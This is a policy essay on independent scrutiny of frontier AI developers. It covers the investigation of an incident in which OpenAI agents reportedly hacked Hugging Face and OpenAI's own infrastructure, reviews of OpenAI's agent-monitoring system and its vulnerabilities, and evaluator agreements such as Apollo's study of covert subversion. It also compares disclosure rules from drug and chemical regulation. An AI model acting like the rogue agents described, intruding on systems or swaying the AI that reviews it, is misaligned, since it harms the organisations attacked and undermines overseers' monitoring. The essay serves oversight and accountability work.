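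Cotra told the Times that the team's view of the incident "changed in big ways" over those six days. The researchers didn't understand important facts about how the agents had organised themselves until the last day. If the investigation had ended after two days, as planned, the team might have published a less accurate account that readers would have had no way to correct.

OpenAI eventually provided more than 1,000 transcripts, which the researchers described as "extremely long". If all three had done nothing but read for 12 hours a day, they would have had about 13 minutes for each one:

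3 people × 6 days × 12 hours × 60 minutes ÷ 1,000 transcripts ≈ 13 minutes

They therefore had AI agents do most of the reading. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reported that they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. Wijk called the AI analysis "very credulous", because the rogue agents' own reasoning often swayed it. The team did not notice Sol lying but was not confident it would have detected any lies.

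Better tools might make future investigations faster, but a developer shouldn't expect three people to check this much material in a few days. The public also shouldn't take "independent researchers reviewed the transcripts" to mean that a person read them.

#### Limits on the questions

OpenAI asked the team to look only at events between July 7 and July 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Redwood's online version of the report gives the period as June 26 to July 13. By either account, the investigation covered only part of an incident that lasted about two months. OpenAI's report covers the whole incident, but in less depth.

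Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, told the Times that the investigation had "arguably not even" covered the most important parts. He thought the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure mattered more for judging the incident's severity and whether OpenAI was fixing the problem. His criticism is notable because Redwood took part in the investigation and might want more work with OpenAI.

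The team also couldn't query the model involved or directly access relevant infrastructure data. Transcripts can show what an agent did and the reasoning it wrote down, but investigators need to change its instructions or circumstances and run it again to find out why it behaved that way. In a LessWrong forum discussion of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, a reader made this objection and complained that the model the team couldn't query was responsible for 95% of the activity. Another replied that OpenAI had at least let the investigators return when their first access was insufficient.

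METR wants much more access for future investigations. Soon after OpenAI disclosed the attack, METR proposed that independent researchers lead or thoroughly review investigations of the worst incidents. The researchers would be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

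#### Redactions and edits

OpenAI redacted nonpublic information from the report before publication. Wijk and colleagues say that, except where they note otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also disclose that they changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. They stand by their findings and praise the access the company ultimately provided.

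These statements make it less likely that OpenAI hid one of the team's important findings, but they can't show whether OpenAI held relevant evidence that the team never saw. The late transcripts show that this is a serious possibility even when a developer cooperates, since the researchers had to notice the gaps before they could ask for what was missing.

The researchers acknowledged, Reuters reported, that they did not want to deter developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents, and that this concern affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting. A footnote says their work depends on "strong working relationships with companies". A developer may therefore influence a report without demanding any changes. Disclosing this pressure helps readers allow for it but doesn't remove it.

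### Who controls publication

In a separate review from July 21 to August 11, METR and Redwood examined OpenAI's system for monitoring AI agents. Each organisation sent one researcher, who could see internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. They found several vulnerabilities and wrote a 61-page report for the company.

The public got only a broad summary, on October 22. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the evaluators had agreed to this and given OpenAI the right to redact sensitive information. They could not independently disclose redactions, which they had done in some earlier evaluations. Even if the vulnerabilities had to stay secret until OpenAI fixed them, there was no need to keep secret whether anything had been redacted.

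The evaluators had more access to OpenAI's systems than in the Hugging Face investigation but published much less. They described the exercise as a pilot and expected more transparency in future. OpenAI and Anthropic had by then promised more transparency, but the terms were in dispute.

#### The promises and the negotiations

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators and said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-like access, and the company said assessors should have "editorial independence".

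Reuters reported on October 13 that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Its account relies on two unnamed people familiar with the discussions, who said the companies were still seeking strict editorial control on October 5. One of them said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have changed by October 8.

Both companies disputed parts of this account:

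- Anthropic said the description did not accurately characterise all of its discussions. Evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, evaluation criteria, conclusions and what they published. For new firms, Anthropic reserved the right to comment on reports and approve them while the two sides established a working relationship.
- OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

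Anthropic's reply partly confirms the story. A right to approve a new evaluator's report is a form of editorial control, even if temporary. New evaluators may need help to avoid revealing secrets by mistake, but a right to redact specific passages could meet that need. A right to approve the whole report would also let Anthropic block an unwelcome conclusion.

OpenAI's position is closer to editorial independence, but how much evaluators can publish depends largely on what counts as "confidential". Reuters saw an existing contract that can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. If that term covers everything an evaluator learns inside the company, the developer can keep evidence out of a report by refusing consent, even without a right to approve the text.

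The companies are legitimately concerned that evaluators could take trade secrets to rivals. According to Reuters' sources, the companies discussed having employees watch evaluators work and preventing an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The second measure could harm the public because few organisations can do this work, and an evaluator that sees several companies can compare them. An evaluator that depends on a single company for access is also in a weaker position to criticise it.

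#### A redaction that affected the conclusions

The same information can be both a trade secret and evidence about risk. In November 2026, METR published a report on how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz quotes METR as saying that Anthropic redacted some of the key findings that most informed METR's conclusions about risk. He adds that the missing material included the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow further acceleration.

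A competitor could plausibly learn something from a detailed account of where Anthropic's research gets stuck, but that account is also what readers most need to judge whether the acceleration will continue. METR's disclosure at least lets readers know that they can't check this part of the argument. It would be even better if a second independent body read the redacted analysis and published its own view.

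### Proposed terms and actual agreements

On September 18, the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, published an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). More than 100 people had signed it at the time, and Reuters later counted over 200. The signatories set five conditions:

- Evaluators must be meaningfully independent and have full editorial control. No developer should own them, have other significant business with them or make payment depend on their findings.
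- Developers should embed several organisations with different expertise and let them publish their disagreements.
- Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms. They should be able to speak directly to the company's board.
- Developers must not retaliate over unflattering conclusions, and evaluators need funding that would survive such conclusions.
- Evaluators should have the same access as senior employees who do comparable work, except to sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties.

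The letter cites the Forum's AEF-1 standard as an example of how to turn such conditions into agreed terms. AEF-1 sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations, including "sufficient technical access" to assess whatever the evaluator is testing. METR, Transluce and SecureBio were early adopters. A shared standard saves evaluators from negotiating every condition with a much more powerful company. But developers and evaluators can disagree about what is "sufficient", and Charnock and colleagues note that AEF-1 doesn't specify when each kind of access is necessary.

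In a GovAI paper, Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. The reports would cover the scope, findings, supporting evidence, uncertainties and any recommendations the developer hasn't yet addressed. Developers would see each report before publication and have a narrow right to redact sensitive information. Evaluators would keep editorial control and indicate whether any redactions were material to the conclusions.

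A quarterly report suits companies that release new models every few weeks and change their internal systems even more often. Its main drawback is that evaluators may spend much of each quarter writing the report and negotiating redactions, which would leave them less time to investigate. Short updates between full reports could help, as long as they list what has changed.

#### The White House accord

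In late September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. One of its four safety measures is to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as quoted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

The accord is voluntary, though Trump has called it "morally binding", and it doesn't specify how evaluators should carry out their reviews. A company could plausibly claim to have kept its promise of independent assessment by hiring one evaluator for a narrow review. The accord is therefore more useful as a public commitment to some kind of independent assessment than as a guide to what evaluators may see or publish.

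#### OpenAI's November agreements

On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations and linked them to its commitments under the accord:

- Apollo Research will study whether models could covertly work against OpenAI and whether the company's safeguards would detect this.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training that rewards a model for successful results). The two have also preliminarily agreed on another assessment of OpenAI's monitoring.
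- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, and publish some of what it learns.

Apollo has described its terms in the most detail. The table compares them with the two proposals:

| | Evaluators' letter | GovAI paper | Apollo's agreement with OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Same as senior employees doing comparable work | Same as employees doing similar work | Selected models, records and staff |
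| Grounds for redaction | Critical interests in intellectual property, privacy, security and public safety, with a time limit | Narrowly defined sensitive information | Confidential information, including evidence for conclusions |
| Redaction of a finding because it is unfavourable | Not allowed | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| Disclosure of redactions | Openness about findings and terms | State whether they are material | May explain their effect on the conclusions |
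| Reports | Prompt publication not tied to a schedule | Detailed reports at least quarterly | Two reports from a four-month project |

Apollo's right to explain the effect of redactions is a clear improvement on the summer's monitoring review. Under a more restrictive term, Apollo can't publish information based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

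This rule protects OpenAI from having an employee's mistake or a rumour published. But staff are sometimes the only source of important information. For example, an employee might tell Apollo that the team stopped running a test because its results were alarming. If no document records this and OpenAI won't confirm it, readers may learn only that Apollo couldn't resolve a question.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can interview and may withhold information on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. Transluce can use only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI also acknowledged that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI.)

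Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers the four organisations good choices and welcomes the agreements because OpenAI made them voluntarily. But he concludes that the agreements don't fulfil Altman's promise of employee-level access, and thinks Goodfire's role resembles contract work. His criticism seems fair. Ordinary employees can't see every document either, but a senior safety researcher wouldn't usually need management to select which colleagues they could question.

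### When access produces evidence

The title of a September 2026 Brookings article, *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence*, makes a useful distinction. An evaluator might spend months inside a company and still test the wrong thing. Readers can't tell how much the work proves unless the evaluator publishes its methods and results.

The science of evaluation is also immature. Alex Mallen of Redwood told NPR that it is very difficult to make results informative outside a test's specific settings. Stanford researcher Anka Reuel, who co-wrote the GovAI paper, added that evaluating systems of several interacting agents introduces many more sources of variation. Employee-level access gives evaluators more ways to work on these problems but doesn't solve them.

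Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to confirm or disprove specific safety claims and report the results publicly. At OpenAI, Apollo will examine four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitoring could detect the reasoning behind it. Specific claims are a better basis for a report than a general request to "review safety", because readers can see which ones Apollo supported, rejected or couldn't assess.

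Even a precise claim can be hard to establish. Suppose OpenAI's agents produced a million transcripts, and Apollo examined a random sample of 3,000 without finding any attempt at subversion. Apollo could say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.1% of transcripts contained an attempt, since 0.999^3,000 ≈ 0.05. That would still allow for nearly 1,000 such transcripts. To support a claim that there were none, Apollo would have to search far more transcripts with automated monitors, then show how often those monitors miss an attempt.

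Like a useful attestation, Apollo's report should therefore state how many transcripts were available, how many it examined and how it chose them.

### Whether developers act on outside findings

A developer may not fix a problem even after an evaluator publishes it. In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Belfer Center, November 2026), Stephen Casper and three co-authors tried to measure how often companies respond. They collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.

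The researchers then narrowed the list to 211 adverse findings about identifiable models or developers that might pose a credible safety hazard under developers' own frameworks. Of these, 179 met criteria for significant risk that the researchers had set in advance. They looked for a specific and proportionate response to each one, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. A response counted only if the company documented it publicly and explicitly attributed it to the finding.

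The researchers found no such response for 154 of the 179 findings (86%). They documented some effect on government policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

A company that quietly fixed a problem, or announced the fix without crediting the evaluator, would count as not responding, so the 86% figure doesn't mean that companies ignored 86% of serious findings. Deciding whether a response was proportionate also takes judgment, and companies had only a few months to respond to findings from the summer of 2026. Casper co-wrote both papers on evaluator access, so he has publicly argued for stronger outside scrutiny.

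The monitoring review at OpenAI shows how hard it can be to classify a developer's response to findings. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards. If that is true, the evaluation led to improvements. But the evaluators had not verified the patches, and the public can't match them to findings in a 61-page report it hasn't seen.

The study is therefore stronger evidence of poor public record-keeping than of inaction. Poor records are still a serious problem, because customers and regulators can't rely on a fix they can't confirm. In industries such as aviation and medicine, an inspector can often require a company to explain how it will correct a fault, then return to check whether it did.

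GovAI's paper proposes a voluntary version. A senior employee would be accountable for the developer's response, and serious unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body. The developer would publish which recommendations it intends to adopt, along with a plan and periodic progress updates. Continuous access would then let evaluators test the fixes themselves.

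## How to decide between summary findings and underlying data

Developers, regulators and evaluators need a rule for deciding when a summary is enough and when the underlying data must be disclosed. Five rules are worth considering, but each has a serious weakness when used alone. The best approach combines two of them. Someone outside the company should be able to check any claim that a release decision depended on, and the developer should publish the evidence unless it can show that doing so would cause a specific harm. Drug and chemical regulators already make companies justify secrecy in a similar way. Their experience is useful, but publishing the questions in an AI test can ruin the test, which is a problem drug trials don't have.

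### Five candidate rules

#### Enough for readers to form their own view

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) of METR, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, wants outside investigators to publish enough for readers to reach their own conclusions. Cotra calls this "evidence transparency", meaning that investigators publicly share "as much of the empirical evidence underlying their conclusions as possible".

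Her argument is mainly about the risk of losing control of AI. There is no settled method for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control, and a good score on an alignment test may only mean that training taught the model to do well on such tests. An evaluator's verdict is much less useful than the underlying evidence when experts can reasonably disagree about what that evidence means.

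Cotra expects three benefits. Companies could copy each other's safety practices, which system cards rarely describe in enough detail and competitors find hard to share privately. Scientists outside the industry, who gain much less from rapid AI development than company employees do, could help set standards. Readers could also judge the evaluators, making it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one.

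The phrase "as possible" in this rule has no clear limit. A virologist might want the whole answer key before forming a view of the fictional biology test, while most readers would be satisfied with the score and the number of refusals. Cotra accepts that evaluators have limited time and must redact some commercial secrets. Her team described its methods in the Hugging Face report but didn't publish its prompts or code. She acknowledges that outsiders generally have to trust that evaluators aren't lying.

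She treats evidence transparency as an ideal, and it is a good one. But it would be a weak legal requirement, because a reluctant developer could always claim to have shared as much as possible.

#### Enough to repeat the test

New York's legislature adopted a version of this rule in its first RAISE Act, then repealed it. Unlike evidence transparency, the rule makes clear how much a developer must disclose, which is enough for a competent outsider to run the test again. It also follows ordinary scientific practice, in which researchers publish enough for others to replicate their findings.

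However, McCaslin and colleagues point out that even a very detailed report may not allow replication, because the results may depend on a private model, harness or test. An outsider who had everything might also reproduce the developer's mistakes. If someone reran the fictional biology test with the same safety training and the same faulty grading script, they would get about 54% again, which would appear to confirm the original result.

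A careful outsider might well notice the problem, since they would have the script and a fresh set of transcripts. They could also work for a regulator or an evaluator, so that the developer would not have to publish questions about weapons. But repeating a test takes computing time and access to the model, and rechecking the original data is often an easier way to find errors. The replication rule is therefore a reasonable standard for what an evaluator should be able to obtain, but a poor one for what everybody should see.

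#### Enough to check the claim behind the release

A developer could instead start with the claim its release decision depended on, such as "the model knows less than human experts", and disclose whatever others would need to test that claim. OpenAI has made a similar promise, quoted by McCaslin and colleagues, to publish its reasoning for releasing a model and any other context that was "decisive in the decision to deploy".

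A developer may run hundreds of tests, and under this rule readers don't need transcripts of those that had no bearing on the decision. In the fictional case, readers need to know about the refusals because these could reverse the conclusion.

One objection is that the developer decides what was decisive. If a committee considered 30 tests together, the developer could argue that no single result determined its decision and disclose very little about any of them. It would help to define a decisive result more strictly, as one whose opposite would have led the developer to delay the release, restrict the model or add safeguards. A complete list of evaluations would let outsiders dispute the developer's selection.

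A rule that starts from the developer's claims can't cover dangers the developer never mentions. Cotra argues in her article that no company makes public claims covering all the important questions, and that companies' claims about loss of control are too general and imprecise to verify or disprove.

She is probably right about loss of control, where evaluators need the freedom to investigate their own questions. The objection is weaker for a claim that a model scored below experts on a biology test, because that claim is specific enough to be proven wrong. Requiring evidence for each claim might also push developers to make claims that evidence could settle.

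#### Disclosure in proportion to risk

Under this rule, the developer of a more dangerous model must disclose more. Charnock and colleagues take the same approach to evaluators' access. The rule saves effort, since hardly anyone would benefit from 1,000 evaluation transcripts for a small update to a weak model.

But the developer's own tests may determine which models count as dangerous. The fictional developer's faulty score of 54% would put its model in the low-risk group. The rule would then require the least evidence from the developer when outside checking was most needed, and nobody would discover that the corrected score was 63%.

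Another difficulty is that evidence about the most dangerous models is often the riskiest to publish. The Frontier Model Forum's tiers allow developers to publish less when a result is alarming, whereas this rule requires them to publish more.

A regulator could manage both problems by assigning the risk category before testing, using facts such as the computing power used in training or how close the previous model came to the threshold. The category could then determine how much the regulator and evaluators see, without changing what the public sees. Used this way, the rule works well for deciding how thorough an outside check should be, but it doesn't help much in deciding what to publish.

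#### Disclosure unless a specific harm is shown

The last option is to make publication the default. A developer would have to identify any material it wanted to withhold and explain what harm its release would cause. This puts the burden of justification on the developer, which knows the most about the material. Publishing the number of refusals in the fictional test would cause no plausible harm, so that number would be public.

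The main objection is that some dangers are hard to prove in advance. A biologist might suspect that 200 harmless-looking questions would together point an attacker towards a weapon, but be unable to demonstrate it. Explaining the danger could also reveal it. And wrongly releasing a file is more serious than wrongly withholding it, because a company can release a file later but can't take one back.

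The developer could explain its reasons for withholding data to a regulator in confidence, without publicly revealing the danger. For obviously hazardous material, such as correct answers to questions about making weapons, the regulator could presume harm without debating every item. Deciding who judges the explanations is harder. The rule achieves little if the only judge is the company that wants the secrecy.

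### What happened when drug regulators published more

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) evaluates medicines for the EU market. In October 2016 it began publishing the clinical reports that companies submit, which describe their trial methods and results. Companies may propose redactions to protect commercial secrets, but must justify them. EMA's position in *Clinical data publication* is that clinical data are generally not commercially confidential.

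Companies asked to redact far more than EMA thought necessary. In the first year, which covered 50 medicines, EMA accepted only 24% of the commercial redactions they proposed. The accepted redactions affected 19 of 54 applications but only 0.01% of the published pages, according to *The EMA's clinical data publication policy*, a summary by the law firm Bristows.

Companies later asked to redact less, at least for Covid-19 products. EMA's *Transparency on Clinical Data* reports that companies proposed commercial redactions in seven of the 46 applications published in 2022, and that the agency accepted some in three. It rejected redactions when the information was already public or the company's reasons were inadequate. It also advised companies not to black out whole paragraphs or pages.

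These figures show that a regulator that reads each request closely can publish nearly everything in this kind of document, though they don't show whether any company lost business because of the disclosures. AI developers would probably have a stronger case for some redactions than drug companies, because an evaluation report may describe valuable elicitation techniques, while a clinical report contains little about how to manufacture the drug.

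#### The 2020 court rulings

Two groups of drug companies challenged the agency's approach, arguing that toxicology and clinical study reports should be presumed confidential in their entirety. The agency had redacted some passages and decided to release the rest. The EU's highest court rejected both challenges, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court confirms the right of access to documents* (2020). cep's *Third party Access to Documents of the EU Medicines Agency* notes that in one case another drug company had requested the report, so the fear of helping a competitor was plausible.

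The court held that the agency didn't have to presume such reports were confidential. A company that objected had to explain how disclosure could "specifically and actually" undermine a protected interest. A general warning that somebody might misuse the data was not enough. The company also had to identify the sensitive passages and give its reasons before the agency decided. Evidence one company produced afterwards came too late.

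The court upheld the lower court's judgment in favour of disclosure, although its adviser, Advocate General Hogan, had recommended setting that judgment aside. EMA, which won the cases, said they confirmed that transparency must be the rule and exceptions must be narrow. The court's own summary is slightly more cautious, since it allows agencies to presume that certain categories of document are confidential.

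An AI regulator could adopt both parts of this ruling by presuming that the answer key to a weapons test is too dangerous to publish and requiring the developer to justify every other redaction passage by passage. The deadline would also be valuable because a developer would have to give its reasons when it submitted its report, instead of coming up with them after a critic complained.

#### Study 329

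In 2001 a journal article reported that paroxetine, an antidepressant, was safe and effective for adolescents. The article was based on Study 329, a trial in which the manufacturer, now GSK, had assigned 275 adolescents with major depression to paroxetine, an older drug called imipramine, or a placebo. In *Restoring Study 329*, Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues (2015) reexamined the company's records and concluded that paroxetine had been neither safe nor effective in the trial.

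A reader with the trial's original plan and main results could have seen that the claim about effectiveness was unsupported, without any new data. Depression scores fell by an average of 10.7 points on paroxetine and 9.1 on the placebo. The difference of 1.6 points was well short of the 4 points that the plan had defined as meaningful, and the differences among the three groups were not statistically significant (P = 0.20). The company's internal study report contained the same results for these measures. But the article and the internal report also included four measures that weren't in the plan, and reported only those as significant.

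The claim about safety required more detailed evidence:

| | 2001 article | Company's study report | 2015 reanalysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adverse events on paroxetine | 265 | 338 | 481 |
| Patients with suicidal or self-injurious behaviour on paroxetine, out of 93 | 5 | 7 | 11 |
| The same on placebo, out of 87 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The company had mostly recorded suicidal behaviour as "emotional lability". The article also left out types of event affecting fewer than 5% of patients, and it grouped psychiatric problems with headaches and dizziness. Le Noury and colleagues reclassified the events from the words the trial's doctors had used for each patient. They also counted events while patients were coming off the drug, which accounts for some of the increase.

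They then checked the original forms, the nearest equivalent of transcripts, that doctors had filled in for 93 patients from across the trial. They found 23 more adverse events on paroxetine, about half of them psychiatric, that the company had never copied into its patient listings.

The researchers could have found more with better access. GSK made about 77,000 pages available, but only through a remote desktop so slow that effectively one person had to do the work. They could review the forms of only a third of the patients, and at least 1,000 pages were missing from those forms. An AI developer that lets evaluators read transcripts only on its own computers could create the same problem while truthfully claiming to have provided everything.

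The reanalysis is also open to dispute. Le Noury and colleagues disclose that two of them had worked as experts for people suing GSK, and they acknowledge that other reasonable ways of classifying the events would give different totals. The original investigators published a reply, *Response from the authors of the original Study 329* (Keller, Birmaher and colleagues, 2016). But Le Noury and colleagues published detailed data tables and their code, so a sceptical reader can examine their choices. Cotra gives this reason for letting outsiders evaluate the evaluators.

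EMA's policy would probably have exposed the problem with effectiveness, since the agency publishes study reports, trial plans and statistical methods. It might not have exposed the full number of suicidal patients. The policy anticipates releasing data on individual patients, but Mondaq's *EMA relaunches Policy 0070 on publication of clinical data* describes this as unlikely soon. For an AI evaluation, the equivalent would be publishing the method and the average score but not the item-level results. Readers could then detect that a developer had changed its pass mark, but not that it had misclassified its model's answers.

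### How American chemical law treats safety studies

The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) lets companies keep some of the information they give the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) confidential. But its confidentiality section, in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, doesn't protect health and safety studies of chemicals that are on the market or that companies must test or report before selling. The legal definition of such a study, quoted in EPA's *Frequent Questions about TSCA CBI*, includes its "underlying information". EPA can't refuse a freedom-of-information request for one of these studies on the ground that the study is commercially confidential.

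An exception covers details that would reveal how a company makes a chemical or the proportions in a mixture. Broadly, the public may learn what a product does to people, while the company may keep its manufacturing methods secret. Much of an AI evaluation could be divided the same way. Scores and refusal counts describe what the model does, while training methods describe how the company made it. Elicitation techniques are harder to classify because they are part of the test and may also be part of the product.

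For other information, the company must make its claim when it submits the document. It must have a reasonable basis to conclude that disclosure would probably cause substantial competitive harm and that competitors couldn't easily discover the information by studying the product. Most claims also require supporting facts, and EPA warns that "bare assertions" of lost competitive advantage aren't enough. Protection lasts ten years unless the company justifies an extension.

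A company that hides a chemical's identity must still provide a generic name that describes its structure as specifically as practicable. AI developers could describe secret test questions in a similar way. The description "find the error in a procedure for growing a virus" is much more informative than "biology question" and still gives an attacker no useful information.

The Act also ties disclosure to risk. If the agency bans a chemical, the law presumes that confidentiality no longer applies. The agency must also disclose protected information when necessary to prevent an unreasonable risk to health, without considering the cost. Some people can obtain confidential information because of their work, such as a doctor who is treating someone exposed to a chemical and agrees not to share the information.

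These rules need a regulator that enforces them. In 2010 EPA began to challenge secrecy claims in safety studies, and its plan for the following years covered more than 22,000 existing cases, according to EPA's *Confidential Business Information under TSCA*. Many companies had evidently made confidentiality claims that no one checked. The agency now reviews new claims about chemical identity and, for other kinds of information, every fourth submission that contains a claim. An AI regulator with few staff could spot-check claims in the same way.

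Even a clear law can leave the public with only summaries. In *The Trump EPA's latest TSCA gift to the chemical industry is illegal*, EDF, an environmental campaign group, complains that in one risk evaluation the agency accepted a claim of business confidentiality and provided only company-written summaries of most of the studies, and not even a summary for four of them. EDF's legal argument seems strong on the wording of the Act, though the group opposed the agency's decision.

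### Where the comparison fails

The American rule on "underlying information" can't apply unchanged to AI, because published test questions can contaminate later evaluations if models train on them. Toxicity testing doesn't have this problem, since publishing a result doesn't affect how a chemical behaves in the next test. The rule works well for marks, refusal counts and grading records, which show what happened in a completed test, but the developer may need to use the questions again.

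An AI developer that publishes its test questions may have to write a new test, and then it can no longer compare its new model directly with its old one. Medical researchers rarely face this trade-off. They could publish every score from Study 329, for example, and still use the same depression scale in the next trial.

EMA and EPA already hold the studies when they decide what to release, so they can check a company's reasons for secrecy against the studies themselves. Among AI regulators, only the EU's AI Office comes close to that position.

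Finally, AI developers release models much more often than drug companies release drugs. Correcting the record on paroxetine after 14 years could still help doctors because people were still taking antidepressants, but a correction to an AI evaluation might be useless after 14 months. It is therefore more important for someone to check the evidence before release, even if the public has to wait.

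### A worked example

The fictional biology test shows how the five rules apply to each layer of evidence. The allocation below is an illustration, not a summary of any law. The developer claims that its model is below the danger threshold because it scored 54% on the 200 questions, while the experts scored 60%.

The table shows what each rule would make public if it were the only rule in force. The column on risk assumes the developer's score put the model in a low-risk category.

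| Layer | Readers' own view | Repeat the test | Check the claim | In proportion to risk | Unless harm is shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusion and threshold | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Score and margin of error | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Method | Yes | Yes | Yes | In brief | Yes, except secret techniques |
| Mark for each run | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes, with topics disguised |
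| Transcripts | As many as possible | No | Yes | No | No |
| Questions and answer key | As many as possible | Yes | Yes | No | One redacted sample |
| Grading script | If possible | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, without the answers |

All five rules would require releasing the conclusion and the score, but they differ on the lower layers. Someone repeating the test would produce new marks and transcripts, so they wouldn't need the old ones, but checking the claim would require every layer because a fault in any of them could reverse the conclusion.

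Two questions settle most of these disagreements. Does anyone need the material to check the claim? Would publishing it cause a specific harm? If someone needs it and there is no such harm, the developer should publish it. If someone needs it but publication would be harmful, it should go to a regulator or an evaluator, and the public should get the best available substitute. If nobody needs it and releasing it would be harmful, it should stay inside the company. Applied to the fictional test, this gives:

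| Material | Public | Regulator | Evaluator | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusion, threshold and date the developer set it | Yes | Yes | Yes | The claim has no clear meaning without them |
| Score, margin of error and number of refusals | Yes | Yes | Yes | The refusals could reverse the conclusion, and the number doesn't help an attacker |
| Model version, safeguards, number of runs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Readers need to know that the model could refuse |
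| Elicitation techniques | General description and effect on the score | In full | In full | Competitors could copy the details |
| Marks for all 1,000 runs | Under neutral topic labels | With real topics | With real topics | Topic names could show attackers where the model is most useful |
| Grading script | With answers removed | In full | In full | The code contains no biology, and readers may find errors in it |
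| Transcripts and their grades | Number of runs with each kind of problem | 100 chosen at random by the regulator, and the rest on request | All 1,000 | They contain the questions and many correct answers |
| Questions and answer key | One redacted question with the model's answer | On request, in secure storage | All, on secure computers | They could help someone make a weapon, and publication would spoil the test |
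| Names of the human experts | No | No | No | Their qualifications and anonymous answers are enough to check the comparison |
| Copy of the model | No | No | No | An evaluator can rerun the test on the developer's computers, and nobody could undo a theft |

With only the public column, a reader could discover that the conclusion was doubtful. They could leave out the 100 refusals and get a score of 60%, level with the experts. They could also see that the grading script ignores everything after the first 200 words of an answer. They couldn't tell how many marks this had affected, but they would know to ask.

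The evaluator could answer that question by regrading the long answers, which would give the corrected score of 63%. They could publish that score if the developer had agreed in advance.

The regulator gets fewer transcripts than the evaluator at first because it may have less time and expertise. If it picks 100 of the 1,000 at random, it has about a 95% chance of including at least one of the 30 grading errors (1 − 0.97^100 ≈ 0.95), compared with 14% if it picks five. It would still have to read the answers carefully enough to recognise the error.

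The marks are probably the most debatable row. A cautious developer might worry that outsiders could match neutral labels to real topics, perhaps by testing the released model. If the developer can explain how that would work, it should merge the labels into broader groups before it considers withholding the marks.

#### If the model is above the threshold

Now suppose the model scored 75%, and the developer accepts that it is above the threshold and releases it with stronger safeguards. The decision now depends on the claim that the safeguards will stop people from using the model's dangerous knowledge, rather than the claim that the model lacks such knowledge, so outsiders need different evidence.

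| Material | Below the threshold | Above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation techniques | Public gets a general description and the effect on the score | Public gets only the effect on the score |
| Sample question | Public sees the model's answer | Public sees the question without a correct answer |
| Transcripts | Regulator gets 100, and more on request | Regulator gets all 1,000 before release |
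| Safeguard tests | Public gets a brief summary | Public gets the number of attacks, the hours spent and the success rate; regulator and evaluator also get the attacks that worked |

The public loses a little detail in the first two rows because a technique that draws dangerous answers out of a released model could help an attacker, as could the answers themselves. The regulator gains access because the risk is higher, much as American chemical law reduces secrecy when a substance proves dangerous.

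The other rows stay the same. The answer key was already too dangerous to publish, and a model's high score doesn't make it more dangerous. The score, the model's name and the number of refusals are no more useful to an attacker than before, so the developer has no new reason to hide them.

A developer whose model is near the threshold would have an incentive to place it on the side that required less disclosure. The fictional model is officially below the threshold, but its score's margin of error may be wide enough to include the experts' score. When the margin includes the threshold, the regulator should receive the transcripts as if the model were above it. The transcripts already exist, so sending them would take little effort, and in this case they would show that the model belonged above the threshold.
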